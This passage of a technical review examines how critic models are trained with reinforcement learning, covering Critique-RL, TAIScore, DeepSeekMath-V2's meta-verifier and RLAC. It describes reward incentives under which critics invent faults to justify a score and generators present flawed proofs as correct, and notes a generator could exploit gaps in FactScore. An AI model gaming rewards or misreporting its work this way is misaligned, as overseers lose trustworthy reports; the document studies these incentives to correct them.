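Xi and colleagues first trained critics with three rewards, using a 3-billion-parameter model and school word problems. The refinement reward is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in CTRL. The change reward is the revised answer's score minus the original answer's score, as in Retroformer. The correction reward gives 1.0 for fixing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one.

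| Original answer → revised answer | Refinement reward | Change reward | Correction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The change reward is the refinement reward minus the mark of the original answer. That mark is settled before the critic writes anything, so subtracting it leaves the average direction of training unchanged, as with MADA-RL's baseline. The change reward therefore doesn't favour correction more than the refinement reward does. Although it gives nothing for keeping a right answer, it gives −1 for spoiling one.

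In training, both rewards made the generator less likely to change right answers to wrong ones, but did little to help it fix wrong answers. Xi and colleagues call the resulting critics conservative because they encouraged the generator to keep its answers. The correction reward led to more corrections, but it did not reduce how often the generator changed right answers to wrong ones, because the critic objected too readily.

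Each reward also made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind. The differences in refinement accuracy were modest, with values between roughly 77% and 80% throughout the training plots.

### When a critic should leave an answer alone

A small calculation explains much of this behaviour. Suppose the critic assigns probability $p$ to an answer being right. If it approves the answer, the answer stays the same. If it objects, the generator corrects a wrong answer with probability $f$ and makes a right one wrong with probability $s$.

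Under the refinement reward, approving earns $p$ on average and objecting earns $p(1-s) + (1-p)f$. The critic should approve when

$$p > \frac{f}{f+s}$$

If objecting fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils half of the right ones, the threshold is 50%. The change reward gives the same threshold. Under the correction reward, spoiling a right answer costs only 0.2, so the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{f}{f+0.2s} = \frac{0.5}{0.6} \approx 83\%$$

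Suppose the critic rates each of 100 answers as 70% likely to be right. Approving them all leaves 70 right. Objecting to them all fixes 15 and spoils 35, which leaves 50 right. But the total correction reward is 0.2 × 70 = 14 for approving and 15 + 0.2 × 35 = 22 for objecting. A critic that maximizes this reward will therefore object, even though objecting leaves fewer answers right.

The excessive caution under the refinement reward needs a different explanation, because a threshold of 50% is reasonable and the reward is simply final accuracy. Perhaps objections seldom lead to a repair. If the generator fixes only 20% of wrong answers after an objection but still spoils half of the right ones, the threshold falls to 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The critic should then approve an answer that it estimates is only 35% likely to be right. Approving it maximizes accuracy with this generator, but doesn't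 show that the critic rated the answer as probably wrong.

Xi and colleagues suggest that these rewards don't account for the critic's verdicts because they depend only on the generator's answers. A critic that correctly rejects a wrong answer gets no reward if the generator's revision is also wrong, the same as if it had approved the answer. The reward is therefore a poor measure of whether the verdict was right.

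Changing the reward weights can improve the threshold but doesn't remove this problem. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the answering model, not the critic, to decide whether to change its answer after criticism. The reward is 1.0 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1.0 for abandoning a right answer. With the same half-and-half odds, the model should keep any answer it considers more than 41% likely to be right. On three science benchmarks, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy after criticism rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, while rewarding only the final answer added little. The full system also used a separately trained model to settle the final answer, so the new reward may not account for the whole gain.

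### Rewarding the verdict first

Critique-RL splits training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the ground truth and 0 if it doesn't. The refinement plays no part, so the critic gets credit for spotting an error even if the generator can't fix it. In the second stage, the researchers add the refinement reward and keep the verdict reward at a lower weight:

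$$r_{\text{refine}} + \beta_1\, r_{\text{verdict}} - \beta_2\,\text{KL}$$

The last term penalizes the critic more as its outputs drift further from those of the critic at the end of the first stage. It is meant to keep the critic from losing its ability to judge answers while it learns to give better advice.

The verdict reward also counteracts the incentive to be cautious. Assume that the critic always gives a verdict of "wrong" when it objects and "right" when it doesn't. The approval threshold is then

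$$p > \frac{f+\beta_1}{f+s+2\beta_1}$$

In the example where objecting fixes 20% of wrong answers and spoils half of the right ones, the threshold was 29%. It rises to 36% if $\beta_1$ is 0.2 and to 44% if $\beta_1$ is 0.9. The larger the weight, the closer the threshold gets to 50%, where the critic simply reports whichever verdict it thinks more likely. (Xi and colleagues give $\beta_1$ as 0.2 in their description of the experiments and as 0.9 in an appendix, so it isn't clear how strong this effect was.)

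Rewarding a critic simply for correct verdicts has the same weakness as detection accuracy, because a critic that approves everything scores well when most answers are right. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this in a system that writes web pages. The critic judges whether a page meets each requirement. Its verdict score is its accuracy on the requirements the page meets plus its accuracy on those the page fails, minus 1. Approving everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does rejecting everything.

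Meng and colleagues borrow Critique-RL's two stages. They train on verdicts alone for 15 updates, then add a reward for improving the page. They compute that reward from several revisions per critique, so one lucky or unlucky revision affects it less. A single 9-billion-parameter model is trained as both generator and critic at the same time. Its accuracy on a benchmark of working websites rose from 23.5% to 38.9%, though this includes the gain from training it to write pages.

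### Results in mathematics

The main experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The tests were MATH, a set of competition problems, GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. For the 7B model, each cell gives accuracy after refinement and then the critic's detection accuracy:

| Critic | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
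| None | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Imitation only | 51.8% / 67.6% | 78.8% / 79.4% | 59.5% / 68.7% |
| Retroformer | 52.3% / 68.0% | 80.8% / 77.1% | 63.4% / 70.6% |
| CTRL | 53.9% / 71.4% | 81.4% / 83.4% | 65.0% / 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% / 85.2% | 87.7% / 90.4% | 65.8% / 78.1% |

Critique-RL raised accuracy on MATH by 12.7 points. Imitation alone produced about half of that gain, and the full method scored 4.5 points higher than CTRL. On AQuA, it answered only two more of the 254 questions correctly than CTRL did.

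The critic's verdicts improved more than the answers did. On GSM8K, where approving every answer would give a verdict accuracy of 75.7%, the Retroformer critic reached only 77.1%, while the Critique-RL critic reached 90.4%.

The comparison uses reimplementations of CTRL and Retroformer, and it somewhat disadvantages Retroformer, which was designed for a critic that knows the score of the previous attempt. The methods also use different reinforcement learning algorithms, so their rewards may not explain the whole difference in results.

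Xi and colleagues also tested the critics' advice separately from their judgment. They used the ground truth to identify wrong answers, so a critic's mistaken verdict could not cause the generator to change a right answer. The 7B generator then reached 63.1% accuracy on MATH with Critique-RL and 57.6% with CTRL. If every right answer was left unchanged, the generator corrected 32% of its wrong answers with Critique-RL and 22% with CTRL.

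When the ground truth supplies the verdicts, Critique-RL's lead over CTRL grows from 4.5 points to 5.5. The lead should have shrunk if Critique-RL helped mainly by preventing bad verdicts from wasting good advice. Learning to judge answers seems to have improved the advice as well, which is plausible because a critic has to locate an error before it can say anything useful about it.

The experiments don't include a generator that revises without a critique, so some of the 12.7 points could come from having a second attempt. But one pass of answer, critique and refinement scored 58.4%, while a generator trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 49.8% with one answer and 56.8% with a vote over twelve. SCoRe, an existing method that trains a model to revise its own work, scored 56.5%, about 2 points below the system with a separate critic. The critic's verdicts were also 12.7 points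 more accurate than SCoRe's.

### What each part of the method adds

Xi and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method with the 3B model:

| Version | MATH accuracy | MATH detection | AQuA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% |
| Without the first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% |
| Without the second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% |
| Second stage without verdict reward or drift penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% |
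| Second stage with the change reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% |
| Second stage with the correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% |

The row with the change reward gives a rough idea of how much chance affects these results. For a given answer, that reward differs from the refinement reward only by a constant, so the two versions should learn the same thing on average. Yet their accuracy differed by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 points on AQuA. Xi and colleagues suggest that the refinement reward did better because it matches the test measure most closely, but this is unlikely if the rewards differ only by a constant. All the other differences on AQuA are also about 2.8 points, so they are weak evidence about which parts matter.

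The MATH results are more informative, particularly on detection. Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered detection accuracy by 5 points and final accuracy by 1.3. Skipping the first stage lowered final accuracy by 1 point, which suggests that the order of training matters less than keeping the verdict reward. That run may also have had less training, because each stage normally lasts 500 steps. When the researchers repeated both stages, final accuracy rose to 51.0% and detection accuracy to 86.5%. They report the best results from each stage, which may slightly inflate all these figures.

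The correction reward did much less harm here than in the first experiments. With the verdict reward and the drift penalty in place, it lowered the result on MATH by only 0.9 points.

### Hard problems and stronger generators

Both parts of the reward need ground truth during training, so a critic can learn only from problems whose answers people can already check. To help with answers that nobody can check, its skill has to carry over to new tasks. The 7B critic raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on easy word problems it had not trained on, but only from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in several subjects.

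On very hard problems, even the trained critic approves most wrong answers. In another experiment, Xi and colleagues trained a 7B critic on 30,000 questions from the web and tested it on competition problems from AIME 2025, where the generator got 6.7% right. The critic trained only by imitation had a detection accuracy of 6.7%, the same as if it had approved every answer. Critique-RL raised this to 30.1%, but rejecting every answer would have scored 93.3%, since that many were wrong. Even if all the Critique-RL critic's correct verdicts were rejections, it caught at most a third of the errors.

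The main experiments also used the same base model for the critic and the generator. In another test, Xi and colleagues paired the 7B critic with a 72-billion-parameter generator. Critique-RL raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 79.1% to 80.3%, compared with 79.4% for CTRL. The CTRL critic's detection accuracy was also 79.4%, again about what it would get by approving every answer, while Critique-RL's was 89.2%. The Critique-RL critic judged the stronger generator's answers well, but its judgments rarely led to a better answer.

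Xie and colleagues had mixed results when their CTRL critic advised GPT-4o, a stronger generator than the one it had trained with. The critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 20.6% to 23.0% on one set of programming problems. On another, GPT-4o reached 33.4% with the trained critic and 35.4% with an untrained copy.

A correct refinement also doesn't prove that the critique was good. Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o check 600 critiques that preceded successful corrections. It rated 93.3% of them as high quality, but in 3.8% the critic had reached the wrong verdict. In those cases the generator fixed its answer despite the critique, and the refinement reward would still have rewarded the critic.

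### Critics trained for a particular generator

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (August 2026), Kim, Khalifa and colleagues adapted the loop to creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key. They argue that how useful a critique is depends on the generator that has to act on it. A generator may improve its text while ignoring the critique, or be unable to follow good advice.

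They tested this by changing one model at a time. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with a 32-billion-parameter one raised the judged quality of the critiques, but an 8B generator followed them less closely, and its answers improved only 0.09 points more on a 10-point scale. Replacing the generator while keeping the critique the same made a bigger difference, 0.31 points. In one example, the larger critic recommended redesigning a martial-arts story by changing the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax and the dialogue, but the generator made only a few isolated changes. The smaller critic recommended a rival and a stronger mentor, and the generator added both.

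Kim and colleagues' reward, TAIScore, is meant to credit a critique only if all of the following hold:

- The critique identifies a real weakness.
- The generator follows it.
- The part of the text it addresses improves.

A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the first draft, the critique and the revision. It rates each of these points, checks that the critique and revision still fit the task, and then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. The critic writes four critiques of each draft and learns from the overall scores through GRPO. No formula combines the ratings, so the judge could give a high overall score to a critique that fails on one of the points.

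This reward suits a critic meant to improve drafts better than one meant to inform a human overseer. The critic gets little reward for naming a serious fault that the generator can't repair, though a person deciding whether to trust the text would want to know about it. Critique-RL's verdict reward at least gives the critic some credit for rejecting such an answer.

To separate the effect of the critique from that of a second attempt, Kim and colleagues had the same 8B generator revise the same drafts with different feedback. The scores are from WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks:

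| Feedback | Score after revision |
|---|---|
| No revision | 72.33 |
| A critique of a different text | 72.88 |
| None, just a request to improve | 73.30 |
| The same general advice for every text | 73.34 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | 73.82 |
| Critic rewarded for critiques that look good | 74.23 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | 74.44 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 75.11 |

A second attempt gained about 1 point without a critique and 2.8 points with one from the TAIScore critic. An irrelevant critique did worse than none, so the content mattered. Rewarding the critic only for better revisions, the closest equivalent of Critique-RL's refinement reward, achieved most of the 2.8-point gain.

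Kim and colleagues then trained the generator to prefer revisions over drafts, using pairs in which the revision was better. After this training, the generator's first drafts scored 75.96 with the TAIScore critic and 75.63 with the critic rewarded for better revisions. This small gap is uncertain because, as with MADA-RL, the reported error margins of about 0.1 points leave out differences between training runs.

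Updating the critic and the generator in turn over three rounds raised the score to 76.72. As the generator improves, it makes different mistakes and can follow harder advice, so a critic trained on its earlier work may become less useful. Three human raters compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the version with alternating updates on 36 prompts and the version with one round of critic training on 5. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also updates a critic alongside its generator, for tasks such as online shopping. Late in training, revising with the critic's advice raised the shopping reward by 7.54 points, compared with 0.23 for simply trying again.

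The generator a critic is trained for may matter more than the exact reward. Kim and colleagues used TAIScore to train three critics from the same starting point, each for a different generator, and then used each critic to train the 8B generator. The 8B generator scored 75.96 with the critic trained for it. It scored 75.08 and 74.62 with the critics trained for a 4B and a 3B generator, both below the 75.41 it reached with the untrained gpt-oss-120B critic.

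All these scores depend on model judges, and gpt-oss-120B supplied all the training rewards. As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the same critiques and revisions. When neither judge rated two candidates as tied, they agreed on the better one 77.9% of the time. This agreement makes it less likely that the critic learned one model's quirks, but both judges could still miss the same weakness.

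## Rewarding only faults that turn out to be real: DeepSeekMath-V2 and RLAC

Critique-RL rewards a critic for a correct verdict and for a successful revision, but a critic can earn both rewards while describing a fault that doesn't exist. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found the same problem when they trained a critic of mathematical proofs. A critic rewarded only for predicting a proof's score gets the full reward for a correct score, even if it invents a fault to justify it. They largely fixed this by adding a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the faults a critic reports are real. RLAC, another method from November 2025, sends each reported fault to an outside checker instead.

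### A right score for the wrong reason

Many proofs have no final answer for a program to check, and even a correct final answer can come from bad reasoning. Shao and colleagues note that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws, so they set out to train a critic that could find the flaws without a reference solution.

They collected 17,503 problems, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs:

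- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a proof with fatal errors or serious gaps

The critic reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and predicts the score. With $s$ for the mathematicians' score and $s'$ for the critic's, its first reward was

$$R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

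$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. The formula doesn't depend on what the critic wrote about the proof.

Inventing a fault in a proof that deserves a 1 usually reduces the critic's reward, because the critic has to lower its score to match the fault. But when the proof is flawed, the critic can invent a fault without losing any reward. For example, it might guess that a short proof of a hard problem is probably wrong, give it a 0, and make up a reason.

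### How the meta-verifier changes the reward

To train the meta-verifier, mathematicians graded the first critic's analyses, and a second model learned to predict their grades through reinforcement learning. It reads the problem, the proof and the analysis, and gives the analysis one of three marks:

- 0 if every reported fault is invented
- 0.5 if only some of the faults are real, or if they are all real but the analysis misdescribes something or gives a score that doesn't fit them
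- 1 otherwise

This mark, $R_{\text{meta}}$, becomes a third factor in the critic's reward:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose step 4 of a proof divides by $x - y$ without ruling out $x = y$, and the mistake is serious enough for a score of 0. Step 2 is fine. If the meta-verifier judges correctly, the rewards are:

| Critic's analysis | Predicted score | Reward before | Reward after |
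|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only to step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Objects to steps 2 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Objects only to step 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds no fault | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward were the average of $R_{\text{score}}$ and $R_{\text{meta}}$ instead of their product, the critic in the first row would still earn 0.5 for a fault it had made up.

The meta-verifier does not penalize missed errors, because it is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious errors. Only $R_{\text{score}}$ penalizes the omission. That is enough for fatal errors, since the verifier gets 0 for approving such a proof, but it still gets 0.5 for approving a proof that deserves 0.5.

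This gives the critic a small incentive not to report doubtful faults. Suppose a proof clearly deserves 0.5, but the one fault the critic can name has only a 40% chance of being real. Under the old reward, the critic would earn 1 by naming the fault. Now it earns 0.4 on average by naming it and 0.5 by approving the proof. The critic therefore maximizes its reward by reporting a minor fault only if the fault is more likely real than not. This may be a reasonable rule when people have to read the critic's reports.

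### Who graded the improvement

On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed equally accurate. The unchanged accuracy matters because a critic could avoid inventing faults by approving more of the flawed proofs, which would have made its scores less accurate.

This result is less convincing because the meta-verifier did the grading, and the critic had been trained to earn high marks from that same model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect what the meta-verifier accepts rather than fewer invented faults. Shao and colleagues don't report how mathematicians would have graded the two sets of analyses. The improved critic was also trained directly on the mathematicians' grades to do the meta-verifier's task as well as its own, which could have helped even without the new reward. In a later experiment on self-trained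 verification, a substitute meta-verifier had little effect.

A critic can still earn a reward for an invented fault if the meta-verifier accepts the fault as real. CriticGPT's reward model had a similar weakness with invented problems that convinced contractors. But checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues found that models also learn to check faults from fewer examples.

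### Paying the generator to admit its errors

The critic's score then serves as the reward for training a generator to write proofs. Shao and colleagues also wanted the generator to check its own work, but when they asked it to write and assess a proof in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when the separate critic easily found flaws.

They therefore had the generator write a proof followed by an assessment in the critic's format, and rewarded both parts:

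$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{self}})$$

$R_{\text{proof}}$ is the critic's score for the proof. $R_{\text{self}}$ is $R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$ for the self-assessment, where the target is now the critic's score instead of a mathematician's. With the right format, the possible rewards include:

| Critic's score for the proof | Generator claims it is correct | Generator admits the real fault |
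|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | no fault to admit |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |

Without the second term, a generator with a hopeless proof would lose nothing by calling it correct. The extra 0.24 gives it a reason to say what went wrong, but is too small to make failing on purpose the better choice, since a proof that the critic accepts earns at least 0.76 whatever the generator says about it. Repairing a minor error and then recognizing that the proof is complete raises the reward from 0.62 to 1.00, so the best strategy is to look for faults and fix them before answering.

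The reward is less helpful when the generator suspects an error but can't find it. Suppose the critic will score the proof either 1 or 0, and the generator puts the chance of a 1 at $p$. If the proof is bad, the generator has probability $v$ of naming a real fault. Claiming success earns $0.24p$ for the self-assessment, and admitting failure earns $0.24(1-p)v$. Claiming success is therefore better when

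$$p > \frac{v}{1+v}$$

A generator that can always name the fault should admit failure whenever $p$ is below 50%. If it has only an even chance of naming the fault, the threshold drops to 33%, because the reward gives no credit for a general doubt. The generator then earns more reward on average by presenting a proof as correct even when it considers the proof 60% likely to be wrong.

The rewards also depend on the critic's judgment. If the critic misses an error, the generator earns 1.00 for a flawed proof that it rated as correct.

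### Repeated analyses in place of human labels

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler, and the critic needed new training examples with reliable scores. Mathematicians found these proofs increasingly slow to grade. Shao and colleagues first gave them several of the critic's analyses to work from, and then automated the grading:

1. The critic writes many independent analyses of a proof.
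2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a fault several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. A program looks at the analyses with the lowest score. If enough of them are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported fault holds up in any analysis, the proof gets a 1.
5. The program discards the remaining unclear cases or sends them to a mathematician.

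In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figures.

Unlike a majority vote, this procedure lets a few analyses that find a real fault override dozens that approve the proof. If each of 16 independent analyses has a 20% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one catches it is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or 97%. A majority vote among them would almost always approve the proof.

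The same rule increases false alarms, so it needs the meta-verifier and a minimum number of valid objections. If each of 64 analyses had a 2% chance of containing an invented fault that survives the check, the chance of at least one such fault would be 73%, and many sound proofs would be mislabeled. Requiring four valid objections cuts that chance to about 4%, but it also makes real errors that few analyses notice harder to confirm.

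Real analyses are not independent, since they all come from one model. If the critic never detects a certain kind of error, running more analyses will not reveal it. The proof then gets a label of 1, and the next version of the critic learns from that label to accept the error.

### Contest results from experts and from the system's own critic

By the end, a single model both wrote proofs and checked them. For the hardest contests, Shao and colleagues gave it a lot of computation. It started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses per problem. In each round, it wrote eight revisions of each of the 64 best proofs. Each revision used a different analysis, preferably one that had found a fault. The search stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematicians then graded the best proof.

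| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two results were at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. Every problem the mathematicians counted as fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. When the model failed, it usually identified real faults in its own proof. The critic's judgment therefore largely agreed with the mathematicians' on these 24 problems.

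DeepSeek's experts also graded its model's proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems from Google DeepMind. The model beat DeepMind's gold-medal system on the easier half and was competitive on the harder half. The experts followed the benchmark's grading guidelines, but they graded only DeepSeek's model. The other scores came from DeepMind, so differences between graders could affect the comparison.

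Two further results deserve less weight because the system's own critic graded the proofs. In the first, the model outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems at the level of a Chinese high-school league. The final critic analyzed each proof eight times, and the majority verdict decided whether the proof was right. DeepSeek's generator, unlike the other two models, had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that critic. In the second, scores on 31 olympiad shortlist problems rose as the model revised its proofs up to seven times.

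The expert grades are good evidence that the whole system works. They don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison system without one.

### RLAC: one suspected error at a time

The meta-verifier is a trained model, and its mistakes can become the critic's mistakes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, avoid this where they can by checking the critic's claims against something outside the system, such as Wikipedia or a running program. RLAC stands for reinforcement learning with adversarial critic. One round goes like this:

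1. The generator writes a text or a program.
2. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it.
3. An outside validator checks that one claim.
4. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. If it isn't, the generator earns 1 and the critic 0.

A critic gets no reward for agreeing with the generator, so it can no longer score well by repeating the consensus. Inventing faults doesn't raise its score either, as long as the validator is reliable.

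One fault is enough because Wu and colleagues count an output as correct only if it meets every requirement. Write $R(o,k)$ for a mark that is 1 if output $o$ meets requirement $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. An output meets all the requirements exactly when its lowest mark is 1, so the training goal becomes

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(o,k)]$$

The critic chooses $k$ to make the mark as low as possible, and the generator tries to produce an output for which no $k$ gives a low mark. This matches the original goal only if the critic finds a fault whenever there is one. A real critic misses some faults, and the generator then gets full reward for a faulty output.

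Wu and colleagues train both models with direct preference optimization, which takes pairs of outputs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The generator's better output is one in which the critic failed to find a fault, and the critic's is an objection that the validator confirmed.

### Checking four claims instead of thirty

In the first experiment, the generator wrote short biographies of people with Wikipedia entries, with 120 people for training and 50 for testing. The critic had to quote a suspect claim and say which sentence it came from. The validator first checked that the sentence contained the claim, so the critic couldn't earn a reward by making up a false claim that the generator hadn't written. It then checked the claim against Wikipedia with FactScore, an existing fact-checking program.

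The comparison method, FactTune-FS, splits each biography into individual facts and checks them all. Another, ArmoRM, uses a reward model and checks none. The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share right | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
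| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC used 5.7 times fewer checks than FactTune-FS and reached slightly higher accuracy, although its biographies also had slightly fewer correct facts. It needed fewer checks because it tests only four suspect claims per biography, while FactTune-FS tests about thirty. The reduction shrinks to 4.4 times for four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 facts. These figures exclude the computation needed to train and run the critic.

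Checking everything can also overcount a statement in the reward. For example, a sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor can split into six overlapping facts, so it counts six times.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment three times with a 4-billion-parameter model. RLAC averaged 83.1% and FactTune-FS 79.3%, with standard deviations under 2 points, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance in a single training run. The two were closer on medical topics, at 95.5% and 94.5%, and RLAC needed 6.8 times fewer checks. But FactScore both supplied the training signal and measured the final accuracy, so a generator that learned to exploit gaps in FactScore would look accurate.

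In one example, a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud claimed that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque. Before training, the critic objected to the opening statement that she is a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the mosque claim and explained that the prayer had taken place in a church hall in New York.

### Test cases for code

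Nobody can list every input that might break a program, so in the second experiment, the critic reads a program and writes one test input to try to make it produce a wrong output. The validator runs the program and a reference solution on that input. If the outputs differ, the critic wins.

One program was supposed to enlarge a drawing canvas but erased the drawing in the process. The untrained critic tested it on an empty canvas, which had nothing to erase. The trained critic tested it on a filled one and exposed the bug.

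The gains were smaller than for biographies. The average score over nine benchmark measures rose from 55.1 to 56.6 for one 7-billion-parameter model, and from 50.8 to 53.2 for another. AceCoder-Rule, a comparison method that trains on fixed tests, reached 55.9 and 52.3. RLAC used 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.86 million. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tests take little compute to run, so the smaller number of problems is probably the more useful saving.

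### Why the critic has to keep learning

To find out whether the critic's training mattered, Wu and colleagues froze it and trained only the generator. The results for biographies by the 4B model look odd at first:

| Version | Right facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
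| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

Training with the frozen critic gave the highest percentage of correct facts, but partly because the generator learned to write fewer facts. When the critic kept learning, the generator wrote more correct facts and fewer wrong ones. The percentage alone does not show this difference, a limitation it shares with final accuracy in earlier experiments.

By the end of training, about 19% of the frozen critic's objections were right. In the finished test biographies, 17.5% of facts were wrong, so picking claims at random would have done nearly as well. The trained critic's objections were right about 40% of the time, roughly twice the rate expected by chance. These comparisons are approximate because the critics' figures come from training and the 17.5% comes from the test. On code, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell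 from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

Even the trained critic therefore raised more false alarms than it found real errors. This is partly because its instructions require it to name an error even when there is none, and errors get rarer as the generator improves. In training, a false alarm uses up one check, but a human reviewer would have to read and reject most of the critic's objections. To help reviewers, a critic trained this way would first need the option to report no error, which DeepSeek's critic has.

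### What the validator can get wrong

In the last row of the table, the validator's verdicts were random, and the generator ended up slightly worse than with no training. Random verdicts are an extreme case, so this test doesn't show how many mistakes a validator can make before the method stops working.

Some errors are clearly tolerable. The code experiment had no official reference solutions, so Wu and colleagues had a Qwen model write them and kept those that passed the dataset's tests. The tests came from GPT-4o and contained mistakes. A more serious concern is that the generator was also a Qwen model of the same size. If the generator's program and the reference solution mishandle an input in the same way, their outputs match, and the critic gets no reward for a correct objection. Reference solutions from GPT-4o gave almost the same average score as those from Qwen (56.5 versus 56.6),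 so shared mistakes don't seem to have mattered much here.

The method needs a validator that can check the critic's claims. A validator can use Wikipedia to check where a prayer took place, or a reference program to check the correct output for an input. Wu and colleagues expect the approach to extend to fiction and scientific writing, but they didn't test either, and it isn't obvious how a validator would check a critic's claim that a plot is weak.

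### When a proof checker can replace the critic

Mathematics has an unusually strong validator. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step, so a proof that passes doesn't need a critic to search it for errors. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes this checking as exhaustive, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic.

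Around 45% of the 722 papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three manuscripts that Retraction Watch reported as withdrawn had none. A wrong sign normally makes a formal proof fail Lean's check, so a complete formal version would probably have exposed the error before publication.

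Formal checking leaves people one job, confirming that the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that Lean had checked "the proof" could easily be misled.

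Small slips in a statement can also change its meaning. The Xena post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement and would reject only an attempt to prove it. An expert can spot that mistake quickly. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalized, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

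## Learning to find faults from a copy that sees the solution: self-trained verification

DeepSeek needed mathematicians to grade its critic's analyses before it could reward the critic for describing real faults. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) proposed a method that doesn't need these grades. It relies on the idea that a flaw is easier to find when you can compare the work with a correct solution. The method trains a critic to write what a copy of the same model would write if it also had the correct solution, so the critic doesn't need the solution once it is trained.

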